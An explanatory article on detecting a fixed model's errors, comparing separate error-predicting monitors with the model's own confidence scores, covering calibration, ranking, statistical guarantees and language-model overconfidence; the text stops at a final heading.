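# Guarantees for detecting a model's errors: a separate monitor compared with the model's own confidence

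## Base models, monitors and the kinds of guarantee

Error detection in machine learning means deciding, for each answer a model gives, whether to accept it or have a person or another system check it. It is needed because an ordinary model answers every input. Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, distinguish two situations in which this leads to errors. The input may be ambiguous, because it does not settle the answer or because the model is too simple to capture the pattern. Or it may be novel, too unlike the training data for the model's answer to be reliable. In medical diagnosis or engineering, where mistakes can have serious consequences, passing doubtful cases to an expert can still save time, since the expert sees only a fraction of all cases.

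The base model is the system whose errors need to be detected, and it stays fixed once certification of an error detector begins. The detector can use either the base model's own confidence or a monitor. The model's own confidence is any score it gives its own answer, such as the probability it puts on its top option or a percentage it states in words. A monitor is a second model, trained separately, that scores how likely the base model's answer to a given input is to be wrong. In both cases, a threshold turns the score into a decision to accept or flag the answer. Whether a monitor can have probabilistic guarantees that the model's own confidence lacks depends on what those guarantees bound.

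The idea of letting a machine decline to answer is older than modern neural networks. Chow (1957), in *An Optimum Character Recognition System Using Decision Functions*, treated reading printed characters as a statistical decision problem and sought the lowest error rate for a given rejection rate. Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) gave an optimum rejection rule and a general relation between the error and rejection rates.

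### Four quantities and an example

Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, write the arrangement as a pair (f, g), called a selective classifier. Here f is the base model and g is the rule that accepts or flags: g(X) = 1 means that the system accepts the answer f(X) to input X, and g(X) = 0 means that it withholds the answer. If Y is the correct answer, four probabilities describe how the pair behaves:

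- coverage = P(g(X) = 1), the share of inputs on which the system accepts the answer;
- selective risk = P(f(X) ≠ Y | g(X) = 1), the error rate among accepted answers;
- miss rate = P(g(X) = 1 | f(X) ≠ Y), the share of the base model's errors that g does not flag;
- false alarm rate = P(g(X) = 0 | f(X) = Y), the share of the base model's correct answers that g flags.

Suppose a base model answers 1,000 questions and attaches 90% confidence to every answer. Of these questions 500 are easy, and the model gets all of them right. The other 500 are hard, and it gets 100 of them wrong. No threshold on the confidence scores can treat any two answers differently, so the system accepts all of them, flags all of them, or breaks the tie at random. Now suppose a monitor can tell easy questions from hard ones, and flags every hard one. (The example simply stipulates such a monitor. Whether training would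 produce it is another matter.)

| Rule | Coverage | Selective risk | Miss rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own confidence, threshold at 90% or below | 100% | 10% | 100% | 0% |
| Own confidence, threshold above 90% | 0% | undefined | 0% | 100% |
| Own confidence, accepting a random half | 50% | 10% on average | 50% on average | 50% on average |
| Monitor that flags every hard question | 50% | 0% | 0% | 44% (400 of 900) |

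The monitor's false alarms are the 400 hard questions that the base model got right. A monitor that could also identify the 100 errors within the hard group would accept 900 answers, all of them correct, but this one identifies only which group a question belongs to.

The four quantities constrain each other. If the base model's overall error rate is e, the miss rate m and the false alarm rate a, then

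coverage = e·m + (1 − e)(1 − a), and selective risk = e·m / coverage.

Selective risk and miss rate therefore both count errors that get through, but divide them by different totals. If a base model errs once in a thousand answers and the system accepts everything, the selective risk is 0.1% and the miss rate is 100%. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (Brom, 2026), an audit of models that choose among options supplied by the caller, makes the same distinction in the terms of hypothesis testing. A promised accuracy among accepted answers bounds a false discovery rate, which differs from bounding the share of wrong answers that get accepted. Brom, like many others in this literature, counts a correct answer as the "positive" case, so the "false positive rate" in such papers is the miss rate as defined above.

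### Calibration and ranking

The 90% scores in the example look uninformative, yet by the usual standard they are perfect. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, give that standard as follows: a score s is calibrated if

P(f(X) = Y | s(X) = t) = t for every confidence level t.

All 1,000 answers in the example have the same score, t = 0.9, and 900 of them are correct, so the scores are calibrated. Calibration depends only on the share of correct answers among those with the same score, not on which of those answers are wrong.

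The base model's confidence scores do not rank likely errors below likely correct answers. Ranking is commonly measured by the AUROC, the probability that a randomly drawn correct answer gets a better score than a randomly drawn wrong one, with ties counting one half. The base model's own confidence has an AUROC of 0.5, the same as chance. If the monitor gives easy questions an error probability of 0% and hard ones 20%, its AUROC is about 0.78. Each error then has a higher error probability than the 500 easy answers and the same one as the 400 correct hard answers, which gives (500 + 400/2)/900. The monitor's scores are also calibrated, so calibration alone cannot distinguish them from the base model's confidence.

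Other papers make this point with nearly the same construction. In *Beyond calibration*, Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022) describe a calibrated classifier that assigns a 60% risk of cancer to each patient in a group. Sixty per cent of the group do have cancer, but the group could include one subgroup in which everyone has it and another in which only 20% do. They call the resulting loss of accuracy in the individual probabilities the grouping loss. *CALIBER* (2026), a paper on confidence in language models, points out that a model that reports its average accuracy as its confidence for every example can appear well calibrated without indicating which answers are wrong.

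Real systems come closer to this extreme than one might expect. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) sampled ten responses per question from three small open models. Fewer than 5% of the responses stated a confidence below 0.5, and the scores clustered at a few high values for right and wrong answers alike. They then trained one of the models with a reward that penalised miscalibration. Its calibration error fell, but its AUROC did not rise, because the model had shifted its stated confidence among a few favoured percentages until the average matched its accuracy.

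Correcting the scores afterwards does not help much either. If the base model had reported 99% for every answer, mapping 99% to 90% would repair the calibration but still not separate the hard questions from the easy ones. As *COVER* (2026) notes in a study of automatic sleep staging, any strictly increasing correction preserves the order of the scores, so it does not change which sets of answers a threshold can accept. Scores can also lose their calibration without affecting those sets. Halving the monitor's scores, from 0% and 20% to 0% and 10%, leaves them uncalibrated, but a threshold that is also halved accepts the same answers. Geifman and El-Yaniv therefore treat the score in their own method as a ranking and do not require it to be a probability.

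Multicalibration is a stricter form of calibration that can account for the hidden groups. A score is multicalibrated with respect to a class of functions if it is calibrated both on average and within every group of inputs that those functions can pick out. The 90% scores are not multicalibrated if the class includes a function that separates easy questions from hard ones, because the correct scores are 100% for the easy questions and 80% for the hard ones. The scores still pass if the functions in the class can't distinguish the two groups.

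### What a guarantee bounds

A probabilistic guarantee extends an error rate measured on past answers to future ones. It uses a held-out labelled set, which contains examples with known correctness that nobody used to train the base model or the monitor. Suppose the monitor from the example is fixed in advance and accepts 500 held-out answers, all correct. If the true error rate among accepted answers were r, the chance of seeing no errors would be (1 − r)^500, which drops below 5% once r exceeds 0.6%. This supports an upper bound of 0.6% on the selective risk, and the procedure gives a false bound for at most 5% of possible held-out sets.

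Guarantees differ first in which quantity they bound. In the example, accepting every answer keeps the selective risk at 10% but misses every error, while flagging every answer satisfies any limit on the miss rate. A guarantee on accepted answers also does not cover the flagged ones. Xu, Guo and Wei (2025) state this limit of their own method in *Selective Conformal Risk Control*, which defers rejected cases on purpose.

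Then there is the randomness. A different held-out set would have led to a different threshold and so to a different true error rate. Write R(D) for the true rate that results from held-out set D. An average guarantee bounds the mean of R(D) over all the sets that might have been drawn:

E[R(D)] ≤ α.

A high-probability guarantee limits how often the rate exceeds its target:

P(R(D) > α) ≤ δ.

*Training-conditional coverage for distribution-free predictive inference* (Bian and Barber, 2022) shows how much these can differ. The paper is about conformal prediction, a family of methods that output a range or set of possible answers, sized to contain the true one at a chosen rate. (In that literature, "coverage" means this rate, not what it means above.) With α = 5%, an average guarantee allows a method to fail on every future input after 5% of held-out sets and on none after the other 95%. If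 a hundred hospitals each set a threshold on their own data, everything the system accepts could be wrong at five of them and the average guarantee could still hold.

A high-probability guarantee with δ = 5% would permit that too, but its advantage is that δ can be adjusted. At δ = 0.1%, at most one hospital in a thousand ends up above the target in the long run. An average guarantee gives much less control over how often error rates are very high. By Markov's inequality, an average of 5% guarantees only that at most a tenth of held-out sets lead to error rates above 50%.

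The stronger statement requires more data. For the version of conformal prediction that sets its margin on n held-out examples, Bian and Barber restate a result from Vovk's *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (2012): with probability at least 1 − δ, the true failure rate is at most α + √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)). For α = 5% and δ = 0.1%, this bound is about 10.9% with a thousand examples and 6.9% with ten thousand. The guarantee depends partly on keeping the held-out data separate from the training data. Bian and Barber proved that two related methods that reuse the training data can come close to the all-or-nothing case. In *Algorithmic stability implies training-conditional coverage for distribution-free prediction methods* (2023), Liang and Barber recovered the high-probability guarantee for these methods by assuming that modest changes to the training data barely alter the fitted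 model.

Finally, a guarantee holds for a particular distribution of inputs and answers. It usually requires held-out and future examples to be exchangeable, meaning that their joint distribution does not depend on their order. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable. Any difference between the held-out distribution and the deployment distribution is a distribution shift. Under covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes but the chance of error on each input stays the same. For example, if the share of hard questions rises to nine in ten, accepting every answer in the two-group example produces 18% errors instead of 10%. Under concept shift, the chance of error on the same input changes, as when the model starts making mistakes on questions that used to be easy.

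### One particular input

Neither kind of guarantee covers an individual answer, which is what someone who has asked one question wants to know about. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) describes a doctor who tells each patient what range of improvement to expect from a drug. If the ranges are right 95% of the time on average, they could still be wrong for every patient under 25, as long as they are right more than 95% of the time for the rest. A high-probability guarantee allows the same failure, because it protects against an unlucky draw of the held-out set but still averages over patients.

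More data of the same kind does not close the gap. When inputs vary continuously, a held-out set almost never contains the exact input in question, and nothing can be proved about that input from the other examples without an assumption about how the chance of error varies between neighbouring inputs. Barber and colleagues restate the known result that, for numerical predictions, a method whose ranges contained the true value with the promised probability at almost every input, whatever the distribution, would need ranges of infinite expected length. *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* (2026) starts from the same impossibility for any finite held-out set and derives bounds on how validity varies across inputs.

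Weakening the guarantee helps only up to a point. Barber and colleagues considered a guarantee of 95% validity within every subgroup that makes up at least a tenth of the population. An ordinary method run at 99.5% meets it, but with much wider ranges, and they proved that no method does essentially better. The guarantee is easier to achieve when it covers only a restricted class of groups, such as groups of similar patients.

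### Valid and useful

A guarantee is valid if its bound holds under its stated assumptions. Its usefulness depends on how many answers the system lets through and how many errors it catches. Geifman and El-Yaniv note that their theorem holds for any confidence score, but that a badly skewed score can leave the certified bound far from the risk the user asked for. With a good score, the system can still accept most answers. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes, they certified an error rate of at most 1% among accepted answers, with δ = 0.1%, while accepting 79% of the test images. With the limit raised to 5%, the classifier answered 96% of them.

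In the two-group example, a threshold on the 90% scores can keep the selective risk within 1% only by accepting no answers. The monitor can meet the same limit and accept 500 answers, but it sends 400 correct ones for review. How much that matters depends on how burdensome a review is and how harmful an undetected error is, and the guarantees don't measure either.

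## What a model's own confidence can and cannot promise

Using a model's own confidence requires no second model, so it is natural to try it before training a monitor. How well it works depends on how closely it tracks the true probability that the model's answer to a given input is correct. If the confidence score equalled that probability for every input, a monitor that saw the same input could not detect errors any better.

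### Where the scores come from

A classifier computes a number called a logit for each possible answer. The softmax function turns the logits z₁, …, z_K into probabilities that add up to one:

p_j = exp(z_j) / Σ_k exp(z_k).

The classifier gives the answer with the highest probability, and that probability is the usual confidence score.

Each time a language model chooses the next token (a word or piece of a word), it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability. On a multiple-choice question, a single token such as "B" can settle the answer, and its probability then works like a classifier's. Longer answers are harder to score because the probability of one answer may be split among several wordings. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) give the example of a model that may name the capital of France as "Paris", "It's Paris" or a full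 sentence. They sample 50 responses to each question, group those that mean the same, and use the largest group's share as the confidence in its answer, which they call semantic confidence.

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compares three other methods, which all involve asking the model about a finished answer. In the first, P(True), the model is asked whether the answer is correct, and the score is the probability it puts on the token "true". In the second, the model gives its confidence as a percentage, and in the third, as a phrase on a scale from "very low" to "very high". These scores can be very different for the same model and questions.

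### Chow's rule

Suppose that withholding an answer costs d, accepting a wrong one costs 1, and accepting a correct one costs nothing, with d between 0 and 1. Write η(x) for the true probability that the base model's answer to input x is correct. Accepting that answer costs 1 − η(x) on average and withholding it costs d, so the cheaper choice is to

accept if η(x) ≥ 1 − d, and withhold otherwise.

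This is Chow's rule for a base model whose answers are fixed. In the original setting, the rule also picks the answer, which is the most probable class, and η(x) is that class's probability. Because the rule takes the option with the lower expected loss at every input, no other rule that decides from x can have a lower average loss. This includes a monitor of any size whose only input is x. If the base model samples its answers, x must include the sampled answer.

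Ranking inputs by η(x) is also best when the requirement is a fixed coverage instead of a penalty. Let rule A accept the share c of inputs with the highest η(x), and let rule B be any other rule with the same coverage. Every input that B accepts and A withholds has an η(x) no higher than that of any input A accepts and B withholds. Moving from A to B therefore replaces some answers with others that are at least as likely to be wrong, so A has the lowest selective risk at that coverage. Since both rules accept the same number of answers, A also accepts the fewest errors and withholds the fewest correct answers, which gives it the lowest miss rate and the lowest false alarm rate. This argument uses only the order of η(x), so any score that ranks inputs in the same order does equally well.

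Calibration is a weaker condition. In *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, Gopalan and Hu (2025) use a weather forecast to explain what it provides. In their example, carrying an umbrella on a dry day has a loss of 0.1, and having none in the rain has a loss of 0.9. Someone who knew the true chance of rain should take the umbrella whenever that chance is at least 10%. If the forecast is calibrated, no rule based on the forecast alone does better than applying the same threshold to it, though a rule that also considers how the sky looks might.

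In the two-group example, where every answer has 90% confidence, suppose an undetected error costs 1 and a review costs 0.15. Chow's rule applied to the confidence scores accepts every answer, since 90% is above the 85% threshold, and the 100 errors cost 100. The monitor that separates easy from hard questions sends the 500 hard ones for review, which costs 75. If a review costs 0.25, reviewing the hard questions would cost 125, which is more than the cost of accepting them, so the monitor saves nothing. In this example, the monitor helps only when a review costs less than a fifth as much as an undetected error.

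### When training yields calibration

Training data show only whether particular answers were right or wrong, not the true probability η(x). Most models learn from such data by minimising a proper loss, a penalty whose expected value is lowest when the stated probability is the true one. Squared error and cross-entropy (minus the logarithm of the probability given to the correct answer) are both proper. Minimising either over all possible functions would therefore produce the true probabilities, but real training searches a restricted family of functions and finds only an approximate minimum.

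*When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) shows that minimizing a proper loss such as cross-entropy can leave even a simple model miscalibrated. In its example, half the cases belong to class 0, with x spread evenly from −3 to 1, and half to class 1, with x spread evenly from −1 to 3. Between −1 and 1, the chance of class 1 is one half. Logistic regression fits a smooth rising curve, so it predicts less than one half in the left half of this region and more than one half in the right half. Predicting 50% everywhere would be perfectly calibrated, but its cross-entropy is higher, so training moves away from it.

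They also give the exact condition for calibration. A model's scores are perfectly calibrated if and only if no function applied to the scores would lower the expected value of a strictly proper loss, meaning one that only the true probability minimises. The reason is short. If answers scored 70% are right 60% of the time, changing 70% to 60% lowers the loss, and if no score has such a mismatch, there is nothing to gain. An approximate version holds for squared error. Let G be the most that a gradual adjustment of the scores could lower the loss, and let s be the smooth calibration error, a measure of miscalibration that does not jump when scores change slightly. Then

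s² ≤ G ≤ 2s.

If no gradual adjustment can lower the loss by more than 0.0001, for instance, s is at most 0.01.

Deep networks can plausibly meet this condition because a few extra layers can represent an adjustment of the scores. But the condition concerns expected loss on new data. Błasiok and colleagues suggest that earlier image classifiers were poorly calibrated because they fitted small training sets perfectly, which made training loss a poor guide to loss on new data. Large language models are often trained on each piece of text only about once, so the two losses stay close. This explains why many models are calibrated, but it does not guarantee that any particular model is.

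The condition also doesn't guarantee good ranking, because it involves only functions of the score. In the two-group example, a constant score of 90% has an expected squared error of 0.09, and no function of a constant can improve on that. Training could produce a model that separates easy from hard questions and lowers the error to 0.08, but the scores are calibrated with or without that improvement.

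### Language models before and after post-training

Pretraining, the long first stage in which a language model learns to predict the next token of existing text, minimises cross-entropy, which makes calibrated next-token probabilities plausible. Nakkiran and colleagues asked when calibration extends to the meaning of whole answers. They proved that semantic confidence is perfectly calibrated exactly when no adjustment of a certain kind would lower the model's loss. One such adjustment is to make every wording of the favoured answer less likely whenever that answer's total share is 70%. To learn this adjustment, the model must be able to roughly predict its answer before it writes the first token. They therefore conjectured that a pretrained model is calibrated about meanings when it can easily predict the distribution of its own answers from the question alone. They fully proved only the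 equivalence between calibration and the absence of loss-lowering adjustments. The other steps rest on proofs of weaker statements and on experiments.

The experiments support the conjecture. In more than 650 tests on trivia and mathematics, with models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, nearly all the pretrained models that answered directly were well calibrated, including those with a billion parameters or fewer. More accurate models were no better calibrated than less accurate ones, since a weak model can be calibrated by being unsure most of the time. Letting pretrained models reason step by step made them poorly calibrated in mathematics, where the final answer is hard to foresee. On GSM8K, a set of school-level problems, they became underconfident. The most common answer was almost always right, but it made up well under 100% of the 50 samples.

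Post-training, which turns a pretrained model into an assistant, often replaces cross-entropy with a reward. Suppose one answer has a 60% chance of being right and another has a 40% chance. Cross-entropy is lowest when the model gives them probabilities of 60% and 40%. If each correct answer is rewarded instead, the expected reward is highest when the model gives the first answer 100% of the time. This raises its accuracy from 52% to 60% but makes it badly overconfident. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral 7B. The pretrained version and a version trained further on example dialogues, both trained with cross-entropy, were better calibrated than the third. That version's last training stage was direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on choices that people or other models made between pairs of responses.

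Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues measured the change in six open models, with 4 to 70 billion parameters, on MMLU, a collection of four-option exam questions. Their measure, the expected calibration error, groups scores into ten intervals and averages the difference between the mean score and the share of correct answers. They applied it to all four options of each question, not only to the one the model preferred. Averaged over the six models, the errors were:

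| Type of score | Pretrained | Post-trained, in chat format |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer token | 0.06 | 0.22 |
| P(True) | 0.10 | 0.29 |
| Stated percentage | 0.39 | 0.61 |
| Phrase from a verbal scale | 0.34 | 0.50 |

Post-training made every type of score worse, although accuracy rose by almost four percentage points. The training itself caused most of the damage to token probabilities, and the chat format added less than three points. The last two rows probably exaggerate the problem for ordinary use. Three of every four options are wrong, so a model that accepts any answer it is shown does very badly on this measure, even if it seldom misjudges the answers it would choose.

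The finding in the paper's title comes from placing the same answer in either the model's turn or the user's. Post-trained models were more confident in the answer when it appeared in their own turn, by an average of 16 percentage points with P(True), 18 with stated percentages and 27 on the verbal scale. Since exactly one of the four options is right, confidence in them should add up to 100%. The total averaged between 198% and 315% for answers in the model's turn and between 135% and 243% for answers in the user's turn, depending on the method. GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model since overtaken by newer ones, showed the same tendency, with differences of 8, 11 and 22 points on the same three measures.

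The answers treated as the model's own in the MMLU test include options the model would never have picked. The difference persisted in tests without fixed options. It averaged 8 to 20 points on an open-ended version of MMLU, depending on the method, but on GSM8K one of the larger models, Gemma 3 27B, showed a difference of at most about 3 points. As an easy remedy, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues propose presenting the model's answer as the user's when asking for confidence. This lowered the average calibration error on MMLU by 10 to 26 points. They did not separately report how well confidence ranks correct answers above wrong ones, so it is unclear how much the remedy would help a threshold pick out errors.

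### What recalibration can guarantee

Held-out data can repair calibration whatever its cause, and the repair can carry a guarantee that assumes nothing about the model. Choose B intervals of scores, called bins, before looking at the held-out set. Then replace every score in a bin with the share of correct answers among the n_b held-out examples that fall in it. If held-out and future examples are independent draws from one distribution, correctness within a bin behaves like repeated tosses of one biased coin. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far the observed share can stray from the true one. Splitting the allowed failure probability δ equally among the bins gives, with probability at least 1 − δ and for every bin at once,

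|true accuracy in the bin − new score| ≤ √(ln(2B/δ) / (2n_b)).

With ten bins, δ = 5% and 1,000 held-out examples in each bin, the new scores are within 5.5 percentage points of the true accuracies. With 10,000 in each, they are within 1.7 points. This high-probability guarantee holds for any chatbot, however poorly calibrated, as well as for a purpose-built monitor.

The argument requires grouping scores into bins. If scores vary continuously, hardly any two answers share a score, so the held-out set contains almost no direct evidence about accuracy at any exact score. Smoother corrections, which fit a simple curve to the scores, are popular, but Błasiok and colleagues noted in 2023 that they lacked rigorous bounds on the remaining calibration error.

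The guarantee also covers only the average accuracy within a bin, so it does not help separate easy questions from hard ones that share a score. Strictly increasing corrections do not change the ranking of answers, and binning can make it worse because answers that had different scores now tie. Rabanser and Papernot advise against binning for deciding which answers to accept. A system can avoid these ties by reporting the bin's accuracy but still ranking answers by their original scores.

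Temperature scaling, the most widely used correction, is a partial exception to the rule about ranking. It divides all the logits by one number T before applying the softmax, and developers choose the T that fits the held-out data best. A T above 1 brings the probabilities closer together and so reduces overconfidence. With two possible answers, confidence depends only on the difference between the two logits, and the answer with the larger difference has the higher confidence at every T. With three or more, it depends on all the rivals:

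confidence = 1 / (1 + Σ_j r_j^(1/T)),

where r_j is the probability of rival answer j divided by that of the top answer, both at T = 1.

Rabanser and Papernot give an example with three options in which raising the temperature T reverses which of two inputs has the higher confidence. The first input has logits −2, −3 and −3, so both rivals trail the top answer by the same moderate amount. The second has logits 0, −0.1 and −3, so one rival is very close and the other is far behind. At T = 1, the first input has the higher confidence, 57.6% against 51.2%. At T = 3, it has the lower confidence, 41.1% against 42.8%, because the higher temperature raises the combined probability of the two moderate rivals more than that of the close and distant ones.

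They argue that such swaps are very rare because the two confidence curves can meet only at isolated temperatures. But after the curves cross, the order stays reversed until they cross again, so a swap needs only a crossing somewhere between 1 and the chosen T. How much the swaps matter has to be measured.

### The gap to a perfect ranking

A perfect ranking would accept all the correct answers before any wrong one. If the base model's overall accuracy is a, the accuracy among accepted answers would then be 100% up to coverage a, and a/c at any higher coverage c. Rabanser and Papernot define the gap Δ(c) as this ideal accuracy minus the actual accuracy at coverage c, and they bound it by a sum of five terms:

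Δ(c) ≤ ε_Bayes + ε_approx + ε_rank + ε_stat + ε_misc.

The bound is stated for two classes, with q(x) denoting the probability of the more likely class at input x. This probability is the best accuracy any model could have at that input.

- ε_Bayes is the average of 1 − q(x) over accepted inputs. It measures errors that no model could avoid, because the input does not settle the answer.
- ε_approx measures how far the base model falls short of the best possible one on accepted inputs. A suitable definition is the average of q(x) − η(x).
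- ε_rank is the average of η(x) over the inputs with the highest η(x), minus its average over the inputs that the score actually selects. This is the accuracy lost by accepting the wrong inputs.
- ε_stat covers chance variation in a test on n examples and shrinks in proportion to √(ln(1/δ)/n).
- ε_misc collects practical faults, including incomplete training, distribution shift, error in setting the threshold and ties between scores.

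The definition of ε_approx above differs from the paper's, which uses the average distance between η(x) and the probability of class 1. That distance is zero wherever the model predicts class 1, even if the prediction is bad, so the bound can fail. Suppose class 1 has a 30% chance at every input and the model always predicts it. At 30% coverage the gap is 70 points, but the paper's first three terms sum to 30. Using q(x) − η(x) instead raises the sum to 70 in this example and makes the inequality hold in general.

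The corrected sum is still a loose bound. Its first two terms alone add up to the entire selective risk, so the five terms are not shares of the gap. The gap is exactly the sum of ε_rank and the gap that would remain if the system ranked inputs by η(x). A monitor that sees the same inputs can reduce only ε_rank.

In the two-group example, suppose that each hard question has an 80% chance of a correct answer and that the input gives no further information about which answers are correct. At 50% coverage, the constant confidence score gives 90% accuracy and ranking by η(x) gives 100%, so the whole 10-point gap is ranking error. The gap is also 10 points at 90% coverage, but ranking by η(x) now has to accept 400 of the hard questions, and its accuracy is 91.1%. Ranking error therefore accounts for only 1.1 points of the gap, and the monitor cannot remove the other 8.9.

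Rabanser and Papernot tested several of the terms by measuring the gap's average over all coverages. For Gemma 3 4B, a small language model from Google, the average gap on MMLU was 0.107. It was 0.018 on the quarter of questions they classed as easiest and 0.316 on the noisiest quarter. They sorted the questions by how much people and language models agreed on them. Agreement reflects difficulty as well as ambiguity, so the contrast does not isolate ε_Bayes. The 12-billion-parameter version had a smaller average gap on the full set, 0.082.

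*Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*, Rabanser's doctoral thesis (2025), reports a comparison for the ranking term between plain softmax confidence, temperature scaling and a deep ensemble, which averages the outputs of five networks trained from different random starting points. The methods were tested with three kinds of network on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes. Each cell gives the average gap, then the calibration error.

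| Network | Softmax | Temperature scaling | Deep ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | 0.086, 0.142 | 0.085, 0.008 | 0.065, 0.019 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.033, 0.052 | 0.033, 0.045 | 0.026, 0.026 |
| WideResNet-50 | 0.031, 0.066 | 0.032, 0.050 | 0.026, 0.030 |

In the small network, temperature scaling removed almost all of the calibration error. With 100 classes, it could have changed how the answers ranked by confidence, but it moved the gap by no more than 0.001 in any of the three networks. The ensemble reduced the gap by 16% to 24%, even though its calibration error in the small network was higher than temperature scaling's.

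The ensemble's advantage may not come entirely from better ranking. Averaging five networks changes the answers as well as the scores, and the gap depends on both. Here the base model is fixed, so the ensemble's scores could only be used to flag that model's errors, and the comparison did not test that use.

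## How a monitor is trained to predict errors

Training a monitor is ordinary supervised learning in which the thing to predict is whether the base model gets an answer wrong. It takes five steps:

1. Run the fixed base model on examples that played no part in its training.
2. Mark each answer right or wrong.
3. Choose what the monitor sees, such as the input, the answer, or the base model's probabilities or internal activations.
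4. Train the monitor to predict the marks.
5. Use its output on new inputs as a score, and set the threshold on a separate held-out labelled set.

We write φ for all the information the monitor receives about an answer. If training minimises a proper loss, the ideal output is P(wrong | φ), the error rate among answers with the same φ. The choice of φ therefore limits what the monitor can learn. In the two-group example, a monitor given only the 90% confidence cannot separate the groups, but one given the questions might learn to.

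Marking answers is easy when each question has one known answer, but open-ended tasks often need a person to judge. In *Learning to Reject with a Fixed Predictor*, Mohri, Andor and colleagues (2023) point out that the resulting labels apply only to the base model that gave the answers. A replacement model gives different answers, so the judging has to start again.

### Why the examples should be new to the base model

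A base model makes fewer errors on its own training data than on new data, sometimes far fewer. In *Addressing Failure Prediction by Learning Model Confidence*, Corbière, Thome and colleagues (2019) report an image classifier that was right on 95.6% of its CIFAR-100 training images but only 66.0% of validation images. A monitor trained on the same training images would learn from an error rate of about 4%, but the classifier's error rate on new images would be about 34%, so the monitor's error probabilities would be much too low. The monitor could also be worse at ranking images by their risk of error, because the errors a network makes on images it has memorised may not resemble the ones it makes on new images.

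Poor training labels don't invalidate a guarantee, as long as the threshold comes from a separate held-out set. They make the monitor less useful.

*PRISM* (Swarup and Hiremath, 2026) describes a system that predicts the winners of cricket matches during the second innings. Its error detector uses the base model's confidence, uncertainty estimates, similarity to earlier match situations and disagreement between models. The detector's training labels come from held-out or out-of-fold predictions, because predictions on the training data would make the estimated risk of error too low.

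Out-of-fold predictions let developers reuse the base model's training data to train the monitor. They split the data into, say, five parts, train a copy of the base model on four of them and run it on the fifth, then repeat this for each part. Every example then has an answer from a copy that wasn't trained on it. But the copies are trained on less data than the base model, so their errors may differ from its errors.

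It is hard to judge from PRISM's results how well the detector works alone, because the system also replaces some flagged answers using similar past matches. In one set of results, 82.4% of the answers it returned were correct, at 88.5% coverage. In another, coverage was only about 57% for 2025 and 52% for 2026. Swarup and Hiremath warn against comparing the 82.4% with the 65% to 70% accuracy of ordinary classifiers, which had to answer every case.

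Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates (2026), in *Improving Model Safety by Targeted Error Correction*, took their labels from the base model's own training set instead. Their detector, an ensemble of decision trees, sees only the probabilities that the base model gives to the possible classes. They compared it with a rule that flags any answer with below-average confidence. The table gives the precision of each method, meaning the share of flagged answers that were wrong. The approximate miss rates follow from the precision and F1 scores in the paper. (F1 combines precision with the share of errors caught.)

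| Task | Precision: monitor | Precision: own confidence | Miss rate: monitor | Miss rate: own confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat and dog breeds | 62% | 51% | 72% | 24% |
| Skin lesions | 67% | 45% | 61% | 28% |
| Prostate tissue | 49% | 48% | 90% | 46% |

A monitor that has learned that errors are rare would probably miss most of them. But Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates also deliberately favoured precision, and they did not train a version on fresh examples, so the labels may not be the cause of the missed errors. Their system then changes some of the flagged answers. On skin lesions, this reduced confusions between benign and malignant from 220 to 145, but the number of malignant lesions classed as benign rose from 67 to 70.

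Fresh examples also have a drawback, because an accurate base model makes few errors on them. Corbière and colleagues trained the same kind of monitor once on the base model's training images and once on a validation set containing a tenth of the data. They measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly the precision averaged over all possible shares of errors caught. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, using the validation set lowered this area from 57% to 33% for one network and from 44% to 34% for another. These networks were more than 97% accurate, so they would make fewer than 180 errors on 6,000 validation digits. On CIFAR-100, where the base model made many errors, the validation set gave a slightly better result, 73.9% against 73.7%.

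### Why the training data must include errors

A monitor cannot learn to tell errors from correct answers if its training data contains no labelled errors. If the data included only the 900 correct answers from the two-group example, a monitor that gave every question a 0% chance of error would fit it perfectly.

Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, proved a more general result. In their setting, the set of true statements is one of a countable list of possible sets, and a language model hallucinates if it can output anything outside the true set. A detector receives the true statements one at a time, and each eventually appears. It can also check whether the language model can output a given statement, and whether that statement belongs to a given set on the list. The detector succeeds if, from some point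 on, it always judges correctly whether the model hallucinates.

They proved that this is possible exactly when a learner could eventually identify the true set from the same examples. Most lists of possible true sets do not allow that. Suppose the possible true sets are {1}, {1, 2}, {1, 2, 3} and so on, plus the set of all positive whole numbers, and the language model can output every positive whole number. The detector receives 1 repeatedly until it reports hallucinations, which it must eventually do because the true set could be {1}. It then receives 2 until it reports hallucinations again, then 3, and so on. The examples include every positive whole number, so the true set is all of them and the model does not hallucinate, yet the detector never stops reporting that it does.

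Karbasi and colleagues use a different example, in which the sets are the multiples of 1, of 2, of 3 and so on. But detection is possible in that example, because the greatest common divisor of the numbers seen so far is eventually enough to identify the true set. The mistake does not affect their theorem.

If the detector instead receives every statement, true and false, with a correct label, detection is always possible. The detector waits for a statement labelled false that the language model can output. It does not predict errors in this proof, because it finds one only after receiving that statement's label. The theorem also concerns whether a model ever hallucinates, not which of its answers are wrong. It supports using labelled errors, but Karbasi and colleagues leave open how many a detector needs and what happens when some labels are wrong.

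### What the monitor learns to predict

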